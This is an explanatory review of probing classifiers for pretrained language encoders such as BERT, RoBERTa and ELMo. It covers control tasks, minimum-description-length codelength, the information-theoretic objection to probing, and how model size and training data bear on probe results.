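# Probing what pretrained language encoders know across model sizes and training data, and what probing cannot show

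## Encoders, probing classifiers and the concern about similar models

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a trained language model. If the probe predicts well on new text, researchers usually conclude that the vectors carry information about that property. They adopted the method because large language models such as BERT had begun to outperform older systems on most language tasks, but researchers could not tell directly from the models' millions of parameters what they had learned about grammar or meaning.

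Most early studies probed the same few models. In their survey *Which \*BERT?*, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) warned that these models were all similar in size and trained on similar text, so findings about them might apply only to a narrow family of models. Judging this concern requires some knowledge of how such models learn and how probes work.

### From text to layers of vectors

The models discussed here are encoders, which turn each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) using the words on both sides of that token. A token is a word or a piece of one. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits a rarer word such as "souvenir" into three of them.

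The model first looks up a fixed starting vector for each token and adds another vector for the token's position in the passage. "Brand" starts out much the same in "a global brand" and in "ranchers brand cattle". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention gives every token a new vector that is a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the passage, and a small neural network transforms the result. From the first layer on, the two uses of "brand" have different vectors because their neighbours differ. A token's representation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it at that layer.

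*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an encoder in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. A ten-token sentence yields one representation per token at each layer, or 120 in BERT-base and 240 in BERT-large, and researchers can extract and study any of them.

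Pretraining, the long first phase of training, needs only unlabelled text. A conventional language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. This does not work for a model that reads in both directions, because information about the word to be predicted would leak into its context over several layers. Devlin and colleagues instead hid some of the words, a method called masked language modelling. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. For each one, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the true token's probability. A special mask symbol replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the last 10% stay unchanged. The mask symbol never occurs in the text on which people later use the model, so this mixture reduces the mismatch between training and use. BERT's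 second training task was to tell whether two passages followed each other in the original document.

Nobody tells the model what a noun or a plural subject is, but grammatical information can build up in its vectors as a by-product of predicting hidden words. This happens to the extent that the information helps prediction and the training text provides examples to learn it from. For example, if the verb in "The cats annoy Tim" is hidden, a model that encodes "cats" as plural will give "annoy" more probability than "annoys", and its error will be smaller.

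BERT was pretrained on BooksCorpus, which has 800 million words from unpublished books, and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia without its lists, tables and headers. For RoBERTa, the other standard example, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked objective but changed the training. They dropped the passage-pair task, drew new random masks throughout training, used far larger batches and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 tokens, which helped bring the large version to 355 million parameters. They also expanded BERT's 16 gigabytes of text to more than 160 by adding 76 gigabytes of news, 38 of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 31 of web text chosen for its story-like style. In one comparison they changed only the data, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and performance on applied tasks improved. They acknowledge in a footnote that the amount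 and diversity of the text increased together, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) reports that ModernBERT, a later redesign of BERT, was trained on 2 trillion English tokens, some six hundred times as many as BERT. The model sizes have hardly changed, with about 150 million parameters in the base version and 350 million in the large one, according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026).

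### Probing step by step

In the notation of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), f is the encoder, x is a piece of text, and f(x) is the representation of x at a chosen layer. A linguist has given x a label z, and the probe is a classifier g that predicts z from f(x).

For example, in the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the word "brand" has the label NN, for a singular noun. The researcher first freezes the encoder so that no later step can change its parameters, then runs the sentence through it and copies out the vector for "brand" at, say, the sixth layer. This vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, is f(x), and NN is z. Doing the same for every word of a labelled corpus produces a large set of such pairs.

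The researcher then trains g. The simplest version of g is linear. It has 768 weights for each possible tag, and it scores a tag by multiplying each number in the vector by the matching weight and adding up the products. It then picks the tag with the highest score. Training changes only these weights, until NN usually scores highest for vectors like the one for the noun "brand" and verb tags usually score highest for vectors like the one for "brand" in "ranchers brand cattle". Finally, the researcher runs the probe on sentences not used in training and counts how often it picks the right tag.

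Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran this experiment on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with hand-checked grammatical labels. With vectors from the best layer of BERT-base, a linear probe tagged 96.95% of the words correctly. Most of that accuracy is possible without context. With GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector wherever it occurs, the probe scored 90.49%, since most English words nearly always take the same tag. The probe made about two thirds fewer errors with BERT's vectors than with GloVe's. The gap was wider on a corpus of web text, where the probe scored 95.21% with BERT and 83.93% with GloVe.

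The reasoning behind such experiments is older than BERT. Belinkov traces it to work from 2015 on fixed word vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) applied it to whole sentences in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, arguing that if a classifier can tell the tense of the main verb from a sentence's vector, the encoder must be storing tense in readable form. They trained probes on 100,000 sentences for each of ten properties and tested them on 10,000 more. For tense, they made sure that no main-verb form in the test sentences had appeared in training, so that the probe could not rely on a memorised list of verbs. Researchers dispute how far a high score supports the conclusion about the encoder, because the probe itself also learns during training.

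Belinkov's notation shows that a probe's score depends on the probe, the labelled data used to train and test it, the encoder, and the text used to train the encoder. Early researchers thought carefully about the probe and its labels, but mostly took the encoder and its training text as given.

### Edge probing and linear token labelling

Two sets of probing tasks recur in the research on size and training data. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which casts many kinds of linguistic annotation into one format. The probe receives the vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence, called spans, and must predict a label for the span or for the relation between the two. It receives no vectors from outside the spans, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the encoder has included that information in the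 spans' vectors. The probe condenses each span into a single vector and passes the result through a two-layer neural network, which makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. Its input can be a weighted blend of all the encoder's layers, with the weights learned separately for each task.

The ten tasks cover eight types, because coreference and semantic proto-roles have two datasets each. The table gives Tenney and colleagues' F1 scores for BERT-base. F1 balances missed labels against false ones and has a maximum of 100. The "word alone" column is their baseline, in which the probe gets only BERT's starting vectors, before any layer has mixed in context.

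| Task | What the probe must work out | Word alone | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" in "a global brand" is a noun | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | In "Mary pushed John", Mary does the pushing | 75.4 | 91.3 |
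| Coreference (OntoNotes) | "Disney" and a later "it" are the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | Whom an ambiguous "they" refers to, where grammar does not decide | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | Whether Mary was aware of pushing | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | The same kind of question, on web text | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Relations | In a report of a pipe burst, the pressure caused the burst | 57.4 | 82.0 |

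The average rises from 75.1 to 86.3, but the gains vary widely between tasks. Context adds 18 points on constituents and almost nothing on the Winograd sentences, which require some sense of what people are likely to want or do. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the encoders of the time captured syntax better than meaning. The large gain on relations looks like an exception, but they attribute it partly to key words, since a nearby word like "caused" reveals the answer.

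Liu, Gardner and colleagues used the simpler design from the part-of-speech example, a linear probe applied to one layer at a time. Many of their seventeen tasks involve labelling each token from its vector alone. These include identifying parts of speech, types of names, the boundaries of short phrases, the senses of prepositions and grammatical mistakes. Because a linear probe can do so little, its successes can be attributed more directly to the encoder. Its failures are harder to interpret. They note that the information may be missing from the vector, or may be there in a form too complicated for a linear probe to extract.

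### BLiMP and how a masked model scores a sentence

The third test trains no classifier. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains pairs of English sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and the other not. For example, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" is paired with "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". The dataset has 67 groups of 1,000 such minimal pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

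A program generated the sentences by filling templates that linguists had written with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Twenty people then judged a sample from each group. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences have little structural variety and often make poor sense. Warstadt and colleagues had already conceded the second point, giving "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example, but answered that both members of a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. That is a fair answer for comparisons within a pair, but it does not address the lack of variety. A high score on BLiMP therefore does not guarantee equal skill with the more complex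 sentences people write.

For an encoder there is a further difficulty, which is that it does not assign probabilities to sentences. A left-to-right model does: one multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL. One masks the first token, notes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true token in view of all the others, puts the token back, and moves on to the next. The score of a sentence W with tokens w₁ to wₙ is the sum:

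PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + log P(w₂ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) illustrates the method with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The method copies each sentence once per token and masks a different token in each copy. When the last word is masked, the two copies are identical, so the comparison depends only on whether "themselves" or "himself" is the more likely filler. The other copies also count, because a visible "himself" makes a plural noun less probable when "patients" is masked. The grammatical sentence should have the higher total score.

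With this method, Salazar and colleagues got 84.2% for BERT-base and 86.5% for the large RoBERTa, not far below the 88.6% for individual people. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) then found, in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, that the method scores rare words far too high. When a word consists of several tokens, masking one leaves the rest visible, and "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" follow it. Their correction also masks the later tokens of the same word. On BLiMP, it raised BERT-base only to 84.7%, but it raised the smaller RoBERTa from 85.4% to 86.7%, above the large RoBERTa's score under the old method. Differences of about a point between encoders mean nothing unless the studies used the same scoring method.

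### The argument of Xia, Wu and Van Durme

Xia and Van Durme had both worked on edge probing, so their warning came from inside the field. It takes up only a few sentences of their survey. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. What researchers believe about the linguistic knowledge of encoders rests on probes of a few models.
2. Those models learned from similar text and are of similar size.
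3. What a probe finds may depend on the training text and on the size of the model.
4. Therefore the findings may not hold for encoders in general.

The first premise is easy to support. Tenney and colleagues probed CoVe, an encoder from a translation system, along with ELMo, GPT and BERT. Liu, Gardner and colleagues also probed GPT and BERT, along with three variants of ELMo. Xia and colleagues wrote, "We are overinvesting in BERT", and urged researchers to look at more models, including simpler ones.

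The second premise is only roughly true. GPT was trained on a collection of books that is also part of BERT's training text, and RoBERTa's training text includes all of BERT's. Devlin and colleagues deliberately made BERT-base the same size as GPT. But ELMo was trained on 800 million tokens of newswire, and RoBERTa on ten times as much text as BERT. These exceptions do not remove the concern about the findings, because models that differed in their training text also differed in other ways. ELMo and BERT, for example, have different architectures and training objectives. Tenney and colleagues pointed this out about their own comparison, and as a check they retrained GPT on newswire. Liu, Gardner and colleagues left a controlled comparison to future work. It would be more accurate to say that the models were either much alike or different in too many ways at once, and the conclusion follows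 just as well from that.

The argument depends on the third premise, which in 2020 was mostly a conjecture. It is a reasonable one, because masked language modelling rewards whatever helps predict missing words in a particular body of text. Xia and colleagues could also cite Colin Raffel and colleagues, who had found that the kind of text used in pretraining made a striking difference on certain difficult test sets. But Raffel's team retrained the whole model for each of these applied tasks, so their results do not show that a frozen encoder's vectors would differ in what a probe can recover.

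Evidence of the right kind was missing, and the survey named two gaps. Its authors knew of no work that probed identical models trained on less and less data, and they asked: "How much (and which) data is necessary for high performance on probing tasks?" Nor did they know of a comprehensive study of what happens when one leaves chosen parts of the text out of pretraining. Probing research, they recommended, should look across sizes and domains of training data and across model sizes. (They also advised a shift from probes towards tests of behaviour such as BLiMP.)

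Few groups doing this kind of analysis could afford to train the models it requires. A single training run of RoBERTa on BERT's original 16 gigabytes of text took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors. Xia and colleagues therefore asked encoder developers to release ablated versions, trained without some of the data, alongside the full model.

Families of related models now exist, but they do not always isolate one factor. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), for example, presents Icelandic encoders from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same open data. Training length grows with model size, at 80 tokens per parameter, so the largest encoder processed some 80 billion tokens and the smallest about 1 billion. A difference between those two could come from size or training length. The developers also trained every size except the largest for twice as long, which helps separate the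 two factors.

The third premise is empirical, and most of the sections below describe studies that test it by varying the amount, domain and content of the training text and the size of the model.

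## Telling what a representation holds from what the probe learns

Probe scores can show how size or training text affects an encoder only if they reflect the encoder itself, and a score can be high for other reasons. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language companion to the research described below, John Hewitt illustrates the problem using a camera as an analogy. Researchers can train a neural network to name the objects in a camera's pictures, but that does not mean the camera has learned to recognise objects. The pictures contain the information, and the network learns to extract it.

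The total information a representation carries about a property is whatever an observer with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the language could work out from it. Extractable information is what a probe of a stated kind, such as a linear one, can recover with a stated amount of labelled data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine an encoder that gives every sentence a unique whole number. The number identifies the sentence, so it carries as much total information about the sentence's grammar as BERT's vectors do. But a linear probe could recover almost nothing from the number about a sentence outside its training data.

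The probe's own learning can also inflate a score. Hewitt's article describes a toy language with three parts of speech and an encoder that treats two of them as one. If the encoder's vectors also identify each word, the probe can memorise from its labelled data which words belong to each of the merged parts of speech. It then scores well on all three, even though the encoder missed a distinction. This is a real risk in English part-of-speech tagging, where a memorised list of words and their tags is often correct.

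### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it labels that it can learn only by memorising them. They assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the real frequencies of the 45 tags in the Penn Treebank. "Brand" might get the tag for a past-tense verb, and would keep it in every sentence, whether the sentence is about a global brand or how to brand cattle.

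A control task trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors, with these random labels in place of the real ones. No encoder can have learned the labels in pretraining, because they follow no pattern in the language. The probe has to learn to identify the word from each vector and match it to that word's label. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang computed it for ELMo, which has a fixed vector for each word at the bottom and two layers above that mix in context. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of units between the vector and the tag scores. These are some of their results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

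| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on meaningless ones. It is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for the large multilayer probe. The multilayer probe's extra tenth of a point in accuracy may owe nothing to ELMo, because that probe can also learn more than nine tenths of the meaningless labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

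On a harder task, preferring the more selective probe can mean choosing the less accurate one. Hewitt and Liang asked probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. The control version randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the real task but did even better on the control, so its selectivity was 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the gap in accuracy as a sign that ELMo encodes some information about syntax that a bilinear probe cannot extract, and they accepted that researchers might sometimes choose the multilayer probe.

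Accuracy and selectivity can also rank representations differently. Earlier studies had found that part of speech was easier to predict from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second, because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The first layer is closer to the fixed word vectors, so it may be easier for the probe to identify individual words from it. Hewitt's article presents this explanation cautiously and treats the result as reopening the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

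The example also shows a limit of selectivity. Control accuracy measures how much the probe can memorise, but it also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2, a left-to-right language model. When they reset the model's parameters to random values, control-task accuracy dropped from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, though the probes' designs had not changed. Selectivity is therefore safest for choosing between probes on the same encoder. Two encoders may differ in selectivity only because a probe can identify words more easily from one than from the other.

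Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted control tasks by asking what a probe could exploit in each setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states. Success rates vary with the position of a state, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. One of the controls therefore gives a random label to each position instead of each word type. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that predict a number, such as the log-probability of a word.

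### Codelength

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the representations of a set of words. Alice also has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations make the labels easy to predict, she needs very few bits.

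An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. If Alice and Bob had the same trained probe, each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to get it to him.

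Online coding includes that cost without sending any of the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the probe on that block and obtain identical results, so Alice can use its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. For S blocks, the total is the online codelength:

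L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ pₛ₋₁(block S)]

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p₁(block 2) is the probability that a probe trained on the first block assigns to the true labels of the second. p₂ comes from a probe trained on the first two blocks, and so on. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, the first of which held 0.1% of the data. The early probes have very few labels to learn from, so the total is small only if the pattern is easy to find.

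As a small made-up example, suppose there are eight words and four possible tags, and that Alice sends the labels in blocks of two, two and four. Without a probe each label costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 16 bits in all. Encoder A arranges its vectors neatly by part of speech, and encoder B does not:

| Labels sent | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| First two, no probe | 2 × 2 = 4 bits | 2 × 2 = 4 bits |
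| Next two, probe trained on two labels | true tags get 1/2: 2 × 1 = 2 bits | true tags get 1/4: 2 × 2 = 4 bits |
| Last four, probe trained on four labels | true tags get 0.8: 4 × 0.32 = 1.3 bits | true tags get 1/2: 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Online codelength | 7.3 bits | 12 bits |

Suppose that after training on all eight labels, the probe gives every true tag a probability of 0.9 with either encoder. Its accuracy on those labels is then the same for A and B. Sending all eight labels with this trained probe would take 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bits. This is the data codelength, which measures how well the final probe fits. The rest of the total is the model codelength, the extra bits needed to learn the probe. It is 7.3 − 1.2 = 6.1 bits for A and 12 − 1.2 = 10.8 bits for B. The encoders differ only in model codelength, which accuracy does not measure.

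Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo and the control task for part of speech, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The codelengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Over about 950,000 words, that is roughly 0.1 bits per word for the real tags and over 0.5 for the random ones, compared with 5.5 without a probe. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Most of the extra codelength for random tags was in the model part of the code.

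They also used a second method, variational coding, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that add more to that length than they save. On the first contextual layer, training for the real tags cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35, while training for the random tags cut them to 272 and 260. The agreement between the methods matters because the first measures how many labels a probe needs and the second measures how large the probe must be.

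Codelength was also more consistent than accuracy. With ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored higher on the random tags than on the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The random seed could change which of the two contextual layers was more accurate, but the first layer always had the shorter code. Selectivity favours the second layer, which does not contradict the codelength result. Word identity shortens the code when it is easy to read and helps predict the tag, and selectivity discounts that help.

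A codelength still depends on the probe as well as the encoder. The online version varies with the probe's design and training procedure, and the variational version varies with the prior, which is the set of assumptions about which weights are likely before training. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that one can choose the prior to favour some probes over others. Codelengths from different studies are comparable only if these choices match.

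### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether probing can reveal anything about an encoder at all. They began by asking what people mean when they ask how much a representation encodes about a label, and answered with a standard quantity, mutual information. If T is the label and R the representation, then

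I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it, both in bits. For English parts of speech, H(T) was estimated at 3.61 bits, and the best probe tested on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty.

The second premise is that an encoder is deterministic, meaning the same sentence S always produces the same vectors. A deterministic calculation cannot add information about something outside its input. If a sentence leaves unclear whether "they" refers to the dogs or their owners, no calculation on that sentence alone can resolve it. The general result is the data-processing inequality, which here means that I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S).

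According to the third premise, no two sentences produce the same vectors, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. This recovery is also a deterministic calculation, so the same inequality applies in the other direction, and I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; R). The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means we know before training any probe that an encoder's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

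The argument does not depend on an encoder's size or training. Every invertible encoder would have the same score, whether it has 12 million parameters or a billion, and whether it was trained on Wikipedia, on news or not at all. By this measure, size and training data would have no effect on the linguistic knowledge of such encoders.

The third premise has support, although a network that compresses text through many layers might seem likely to lose some of it. Pimentel and colleagues argued that there are infinitely many more possible vectors than possible sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later supported them in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proving that a left-to-right transformer (BERT is also a transformer, a network built on self-attention) almost surely gives different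 texts different vectors at the last token. The model's operations are so smooth that two texts can get the same vector only for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Random starting values fall outside that set with probability one, and the researchers proved that ordinary training does not move a model into it. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no two texts with the same vector.

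Their theorem does not cover encoders that read in both directions, so for BERT the premise remains a plausible assumption. The theorem also applies to exact numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that, in large sets of prompts, no two shared a vector at full precision or when vectors were rounded to 8 bits, but some did at 4 bits. At normal precision, then, the third premise probably holds closely enough for the argument.

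Information can be recoverable in principle but still hard to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a text from a left-to-right model's internal vectors by trying possible tokens one position at a time until the model produces the matching vector. This search requires access to the model and to the vectors at every position. A linear probe for part of speech does no such search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for working from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the text behind GPT-2's vectors as uniquely determined but difficult to compute efficiently.

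Pimentel and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in eleven languages. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five languages. The researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but in Turkish the best probe still left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Since BERT's vectors can't in theory contain less of this information, the shortfall must come from what the probes failed to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and urged others to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

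### Measuring information for a limited observer

A suitable definition was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, considered an encrypted message and its decrypted text. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out either from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything the message is about. To anyone else, the decrypted text is far more useful. Their measure, V-information, therefore limits the observer to a chosen family of predictors, V:

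I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the uncertainty remaining about the label when the observer uses the best predictor in V, and H_V(T) is the same quantity without the representation. The formula gives ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe could extract with ideal training if V contains only linear probes.

Under this definition, processing can increase information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds and the second step of the objection fails. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the idea to probing. They accepted the mathematics of the objection but rejected its first premise, concluding that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." An encoder does useful work when it turns a sentence into vectors from which a simple probe can predict grammatical properties.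 Encoders can differ greatly in how well they do this, so it again makes sense to ask how model size and training data affect it.

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed conditional probing, a better way to compare a representation with a baseline. Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the representation's score, which can hide information that the representation encodes. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "brand". Ambiguity is fairly rare, so a probe would score worse on this representation than on plain word vectors. In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline vector and the representation side by side, and another receives the baseline vector and a string of zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds to the baseline.

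This helps explain the puzzle about ELMo's layers. Under ordinary subtraction, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. This halves the gap, so much of the first layer's advantage came from information that the word vectors already supplied. Conditional probing also showed that part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors persists into deeper layers of RoBERTa than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

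V-information does not account for the amount of labelled data, because it assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a representation helps a learner trained on a given number of labelled examples. This measure is zero with no examples and can become negative, since a learner with few examples may overfit BERT's long vectors and predict worse than one that uses only the frequency of each tag. As the number of examples grows without limit, which cannot happen in an actual probing experiment, the measure approaches V-information, or mutual information if the learner's family of predictors includes the true one.

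### The dispute over simple and powerful probes

The best probe for estimating mutual information is the most powerful one. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), the uncertainty about the property T that remains once the representation R is known. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R contains about T, and a better probe brings that bound closer to the true value. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe has learned the task" a false dichotomy. They also objected to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes memorising things such as vocabulary.

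Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by splitting the loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's distance from the true probabilities

A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the true probabilities well. Invertible encoders have the same mutual information, so any difference in their loss comes from the formula's last term. That term reflects how close the probe could get to the true probabilities, and this difference is the one that matters for extractable information.

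There is also a practical reason to use more powerful probes. Pretraining does not require an encoder to store grammatical information in a form that a linear probe can read, and the encoder's own later layers may be able to use information that such a probe misses. A linear probe's failure to find information is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) says in its summary of the literature.

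But choosing the simplest probe also affects which representation looks best. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues restricted linear probes more and more tightly and found that the simplest ones did best with a code that recorded only each word's identity and nothing about its context. They called it nonsensical to conclude that such codes hold more linguistic structure than BERT. They recommended plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes and using harder tasks. BERT had little advantage over fixed word vectors on tasks that label single words or pairs, but it had a large advantage on full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the structure of the whole sentence.

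The most informative way to compare encoders is to use probes of varying power. If one encoder does better with every probe, the ranking does not depend on how powerful a probe should be, which is disputed. If the ranking changes from probe to probe, the encoders probably differ in how they arrange the information, which a single probe's score would hide.

### The untrained baseline

Researchers can also put a probe's score in context by probing the same architecture with random weights. According to Hewitt and Liang, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that untrained layers gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as trained ones. The trained layers were clearly more accurate only when the probe had less labelled data.

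Random layers can help a probe because they still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. The mixture follows no linguistic principle, but a probe can learn to use it. Voita and Titov measured the effect by replacing the weights of ELMo's contextual layers with random ones while keeping its trained word vectors. The table gives accuracy and online codelength in kilobits, and the contextual figures come from the first layer.

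| Task | Word vectors alone | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Dependencies | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Constituents | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

For part of speech and dependencies, the untrained layer saves about two thirds as many bits over word vectors alone as the trained layer does. For constituents and semantic roles it saves only about a tenth as many, and for coreference it uses more bits than word vectors alone. A high score on part of speech or dependencies is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned anything in pretraining, while a high score on constituents is much stronger evidence.

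Studies differ in what they count as untrained. Voita and Titov and Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, and a multilayer probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The architecture and the training of the probe also differed, so the reset may not explain the whole contrast with ELMo. Still, a baseline that keeps trained word vectors tests only what the contextual layers learned, while a full reset tests everything that pretraining contributed.

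If a trained encoder clearly beats its untrained counterpart under the same probe, the architecture and the probe cannot explain the whole score. But the improvement may not reflect linguistic knowledge. In GPT-2, training also raised accuracy on the control task, which has meaningless labels, because it made words easier to identify.

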